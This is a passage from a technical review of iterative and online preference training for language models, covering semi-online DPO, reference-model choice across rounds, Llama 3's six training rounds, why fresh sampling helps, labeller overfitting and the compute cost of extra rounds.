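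A policy that never produces a good response cannot learn one from its own samples. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, Zephyr gained more from its own samples only after a first round of training on external data.

### How often to resample

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varies how often the model that generates the responses receives the latest weights. It calls the settings between fully offline and fully online "semi-online DPO". All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also wrote the responses for the offline runs. The offline runs therefore began with no mismatch between the data and the reference model, and differed from the other runs only in letting the policy drift from its data. A program checked mathematics answers against known solutions, and a reward model picked the best and worst of several chat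 responses.

| Generating model updated | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4 judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | Unstable | Unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 steps | Not tested | Not tested | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

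In mathematics, updating the generating model every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. In chat, updating every ten steps nearly matched updating at every step on AlpacaEval 2 but scored 7 points lower on Arena-Hard. The chat runs used 1,000 prompts, so 32 steps were a full pass through the data, whereas the mathematics set had about 260,000 problems. The number of passes between updates may therefore matter more than the number of steps. The experiments cover one initial model, so these intervals are a starting point for tuning.

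Updating the generating model less often saves time because it can answer all the prompts for the next interval in parallel while training continues. For single-task runs, Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation.

Training runs still needed monitoring when the data was fresh. In mathematics, the policy's distribution over next tokens became much more concentrated during training, and attempts to keep it spread out had mixed success. DPO also diverged suddenly in some runs. Increasing Adam's epsilon, a small constant in the optimiser, made this less common.

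### Which reference model to use in later rounds

Before a second round, the developer has to decide whether the penalty should still refer to the original model or to the result of the previous round. Kim and colleagues recommend the original. If each round reaches its optimum and then becomes the next reference model, the same preferences count again every time, and after $K$ rounds the policy is

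$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{K\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Running $K$ rounds therefore has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $K$. In the A/B/C example with a 60 per cent preference for B and $\beta=0.1$, each round multiplies the odds of B against A by 58. Over three rounds the odds rise from 0.011 to 0.64, then 37, then about 2,100, although 40 per cent of annotators still prefer A.

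One test of this theory used REBEL, which fits the policy to differences in reward and uses the previous policy as its reference. REBEL's AlpacaEval 2 score peaked at 43.8 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. A version that subtracts the reward the policy has already absorbed rose to 44.1 by the fifth round. The result only weakly supports the theory, because the difference is about a point and REBEL's schedule of penalty strengths also changed during the run.

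Lanchantin and colleagues found the opposite problem in mathematics. When they kept the original reference model, responses sometimes became extremely short and accuracy fell. Updating the reference model reduced this risk. Both findings may hold because the tasks differ. In mathematics, a correct solution should always be preferred to a wrong one, so there is no 60 per cent preference to preserve and compounding does little harm. For chat, where preferences are divided, the original reference model is the safer first choice. A developer who updates it should start with a larger $\beta$ and also measure the KL divergence from the original model.

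### Six rounds in Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of models with up to 405 billion parameters, documents repeated rounds at a much larger scale. Meta ran six rounds of the following cycle:

1. Annotators compared responses from two different models to each prompt. These were usually variants of Llama 3 with different training data or methods. The annotators recorded how strongly they preferred one response, and sometimes edited it to make it better still.
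2. Meta trained a reward model on all the preference data collected so far.
3. The best recent model generated between 10 and 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model selected one. Supervised fine-tuning on these and other examples produced a new checkpoint.
4. DPO trained that checkpoint with $\beta=0.1$, mainly on the newest preference data.

An old comparison still shows which response people prefer, so it remains useful for training the reward model. The policy benefits more from pairs that resemble its current output, so the newest batches suited it better because they came from the best models of the previous round. These pairs only approximately matched the policy's output, because several models had supplied the responses and fine-tuning had since produced a new checkpoint.

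For both purposes, Meta discarded pairs that annotators considered similar in quality. It also made the prompts harder as the models improved. To keep DPO stable, it added a supervised term with a weight of 0.2 and left formatting tokens out of the loss. These tokens appear in both responses, so DPO would try to raise and lower their probability at the same time. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computation for its large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

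The report does not compare different numbers of rounds, so it shows that the cycle works at scale but not that six rounds are necessary. It also states that training the largest model on programming examples it had generated itself did not help, and could even make the model worse, until Meta ran the code and used the results as feedback.

### Why sampling may help without new information

Running code or asking an annotator gives the developer information that was not in the original data. A reward model trained on the original pairs adds none, because its labels for new responses follow entirely from those pairs and its own assumptions. This is the central objection that *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) raises to explanations that credit fresh samples themselves. The paper proves that when the policy and the reward model can express exactly the same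 rewards, and training finds the optimum, RLHF and DPO end at the same policy, so online sampling would add no benefit.

Fresh responses nevertheless helped in their experiments. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO with the same settings and number of steps for both the offline and online runs. In the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the original pairs picked the best and the worst. The online policies won by about 10 to 12 points more than the offline ones, whatever fraction of the preference data they used. An online round also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

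Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the difference between checking an answer and producing one. For example, checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing the right direction at every junction. A reward model may therefore learn a simple rule from a limited number of pairs, and online training then searches only for policies that do well under that rule. Offline DPO has to learn the policy directly from the same pairs.

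On this account, the gain should vanish when checking a response is no easier than producing one. One test used two-word summaries, and another online round raised the win rate by only about a point. A second test scored each summary by how many words it shared, in order, with a particular human-written one. A reward model would have to memorise the human summaries to predict this score, and the online round brought no improvement.

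Limited drift could also explain the result of the first test. A policy that writes only two words has little room to drift from its data, so fresh samples have less to correct. The result of the second test is harder to explain by drift. Swamy and colleagues also rule out a simple benefit from more samples, because nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online round hardly changed the result.

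Whether their objection applies depends on how the new pairs are labelled. Kim and colleagues' bounds assume an annotator who knows the true preferences, and Meta paid people for new judgements in every round, so in both cases the labels add information. If the labels come from a reward model trained on the original pairs, a new round can only make better use of the information in those pairs. That may still be worthwhile, but the gains will be limited by what the reward model has learned.

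### Training repeatedly against one labeller

Repeated rounds of labelling and training bring a policy closer to the labeller's mistakes as well as to the true preferences. Kim and colleagues note that if the labels are inexact, the policy converges to the labeller's preferences rather than the true ones, and warn that repeated training on one AI annotator's judgements can lead to overfitting or degenerate behaviour. Suppose a judge overrates long answers by 0.5. At $\beta=0.1$, this error multiplies the odds of a long answer by $e^5\approx148$. If the developer updates the reference model after each round, three rounds multiply the odds by $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million.

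The labeller can also become less accurate as the policy changes. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the smaller preference model agreed less with the larger one as the online policy moved away from the original responses. Online training, like offline training, eventually made the policy worse.

In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat training, responses grew longer because the reward model scored longer responses higher. They limited this by correcting for length when choosing a checkpoint. Online chat training also lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4 to 35.0. When they trained on chat and mathematics together, with the answer checker scoring the mathematics, accuracy reached 57.3, and chat scores were slightly higher than with chat training alone. Adding a second source of labels can therefore prevent losses in performance that the first does not detect.

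A developer who uses one reward model to label several rounds needs to check it against human judgements in each round, using responses from the latest policy. If agreement has fallen, the developer can retrain the reward model on old and new human labels together before continuing, as Meta did.

### The cost of another round

The table compares ways to continue after an offline run on 20,000 prompts. It assumes that the policy and reward model each have 8 billion parameters, the external model has 72 billion, and responses are 300 tokens long, close to the average of 284 in Llama 3's preference data. As a rule of thumb, reading or generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. The figures exclude prompt tokens and show compute relative to another epoch on the old pairs, with stored reference probabilities.

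| Next step | Computation | Human labelling | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another epoch on the old pairs | 1 | None | No new comparisons |
| New round, two samples per prompt, reward model | 2 | None | Comparisons between the policy's current responses |
| New round, eight samples per prompt, reward model | 4 | None | Wider contrasts and a better chance of finding rare good responses |
| New round, two samples per prompt, human labels | 1.7 | 1,000 hours | New information about preferences |
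| One external and one own response per prompt, reward model | 3.3 | None | Answers that the policy may never produce |

Generation takes longer than these figures imply, because a model generates one token at a time. Even so, a round with a reward model takes only a few times as long as another epoch. When people label the pairs at three minutes each, labelling takes most of the time, and it takes equally long for fresh and external responses, so the developer should choose the pairs that improve the policy more.

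Better offline data can achieve part of what resampling does. Kim and colleagues' offline bound also applies to external data, with the external source's coverage replacing the reference model's. In the earlier calculation, $C=1{,}000$ gave 100,000 offline pairs, compared with 3,700 on-policy pairs. An external source that reduced $C$ to 50 would lower the number of offline pairs to 5,000. The measured gains from the two approaches are also similar in size. Kim and colleagues' second and third rounds added 3.3 and 2.3 points on AlpacaEval 2, while Pan and colleagues gained 5.6 points by replacing good chosen responses with the best available, although they used a different model and data.

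A variant of Sun and colleagues' test can decide between another round and external data. For a few hundred prompts, the usual labeller picks the best of eight responses from the current policy. Independent annotators then compare this pick with an external response and with the policy's other samples. The next pairs should come from whichever source usually wins the comparison between the pick and the external response. If the annotators often prefer the policy's other samples to the labeller's pick, neither option is worth paying for until the developer has a better labeller.
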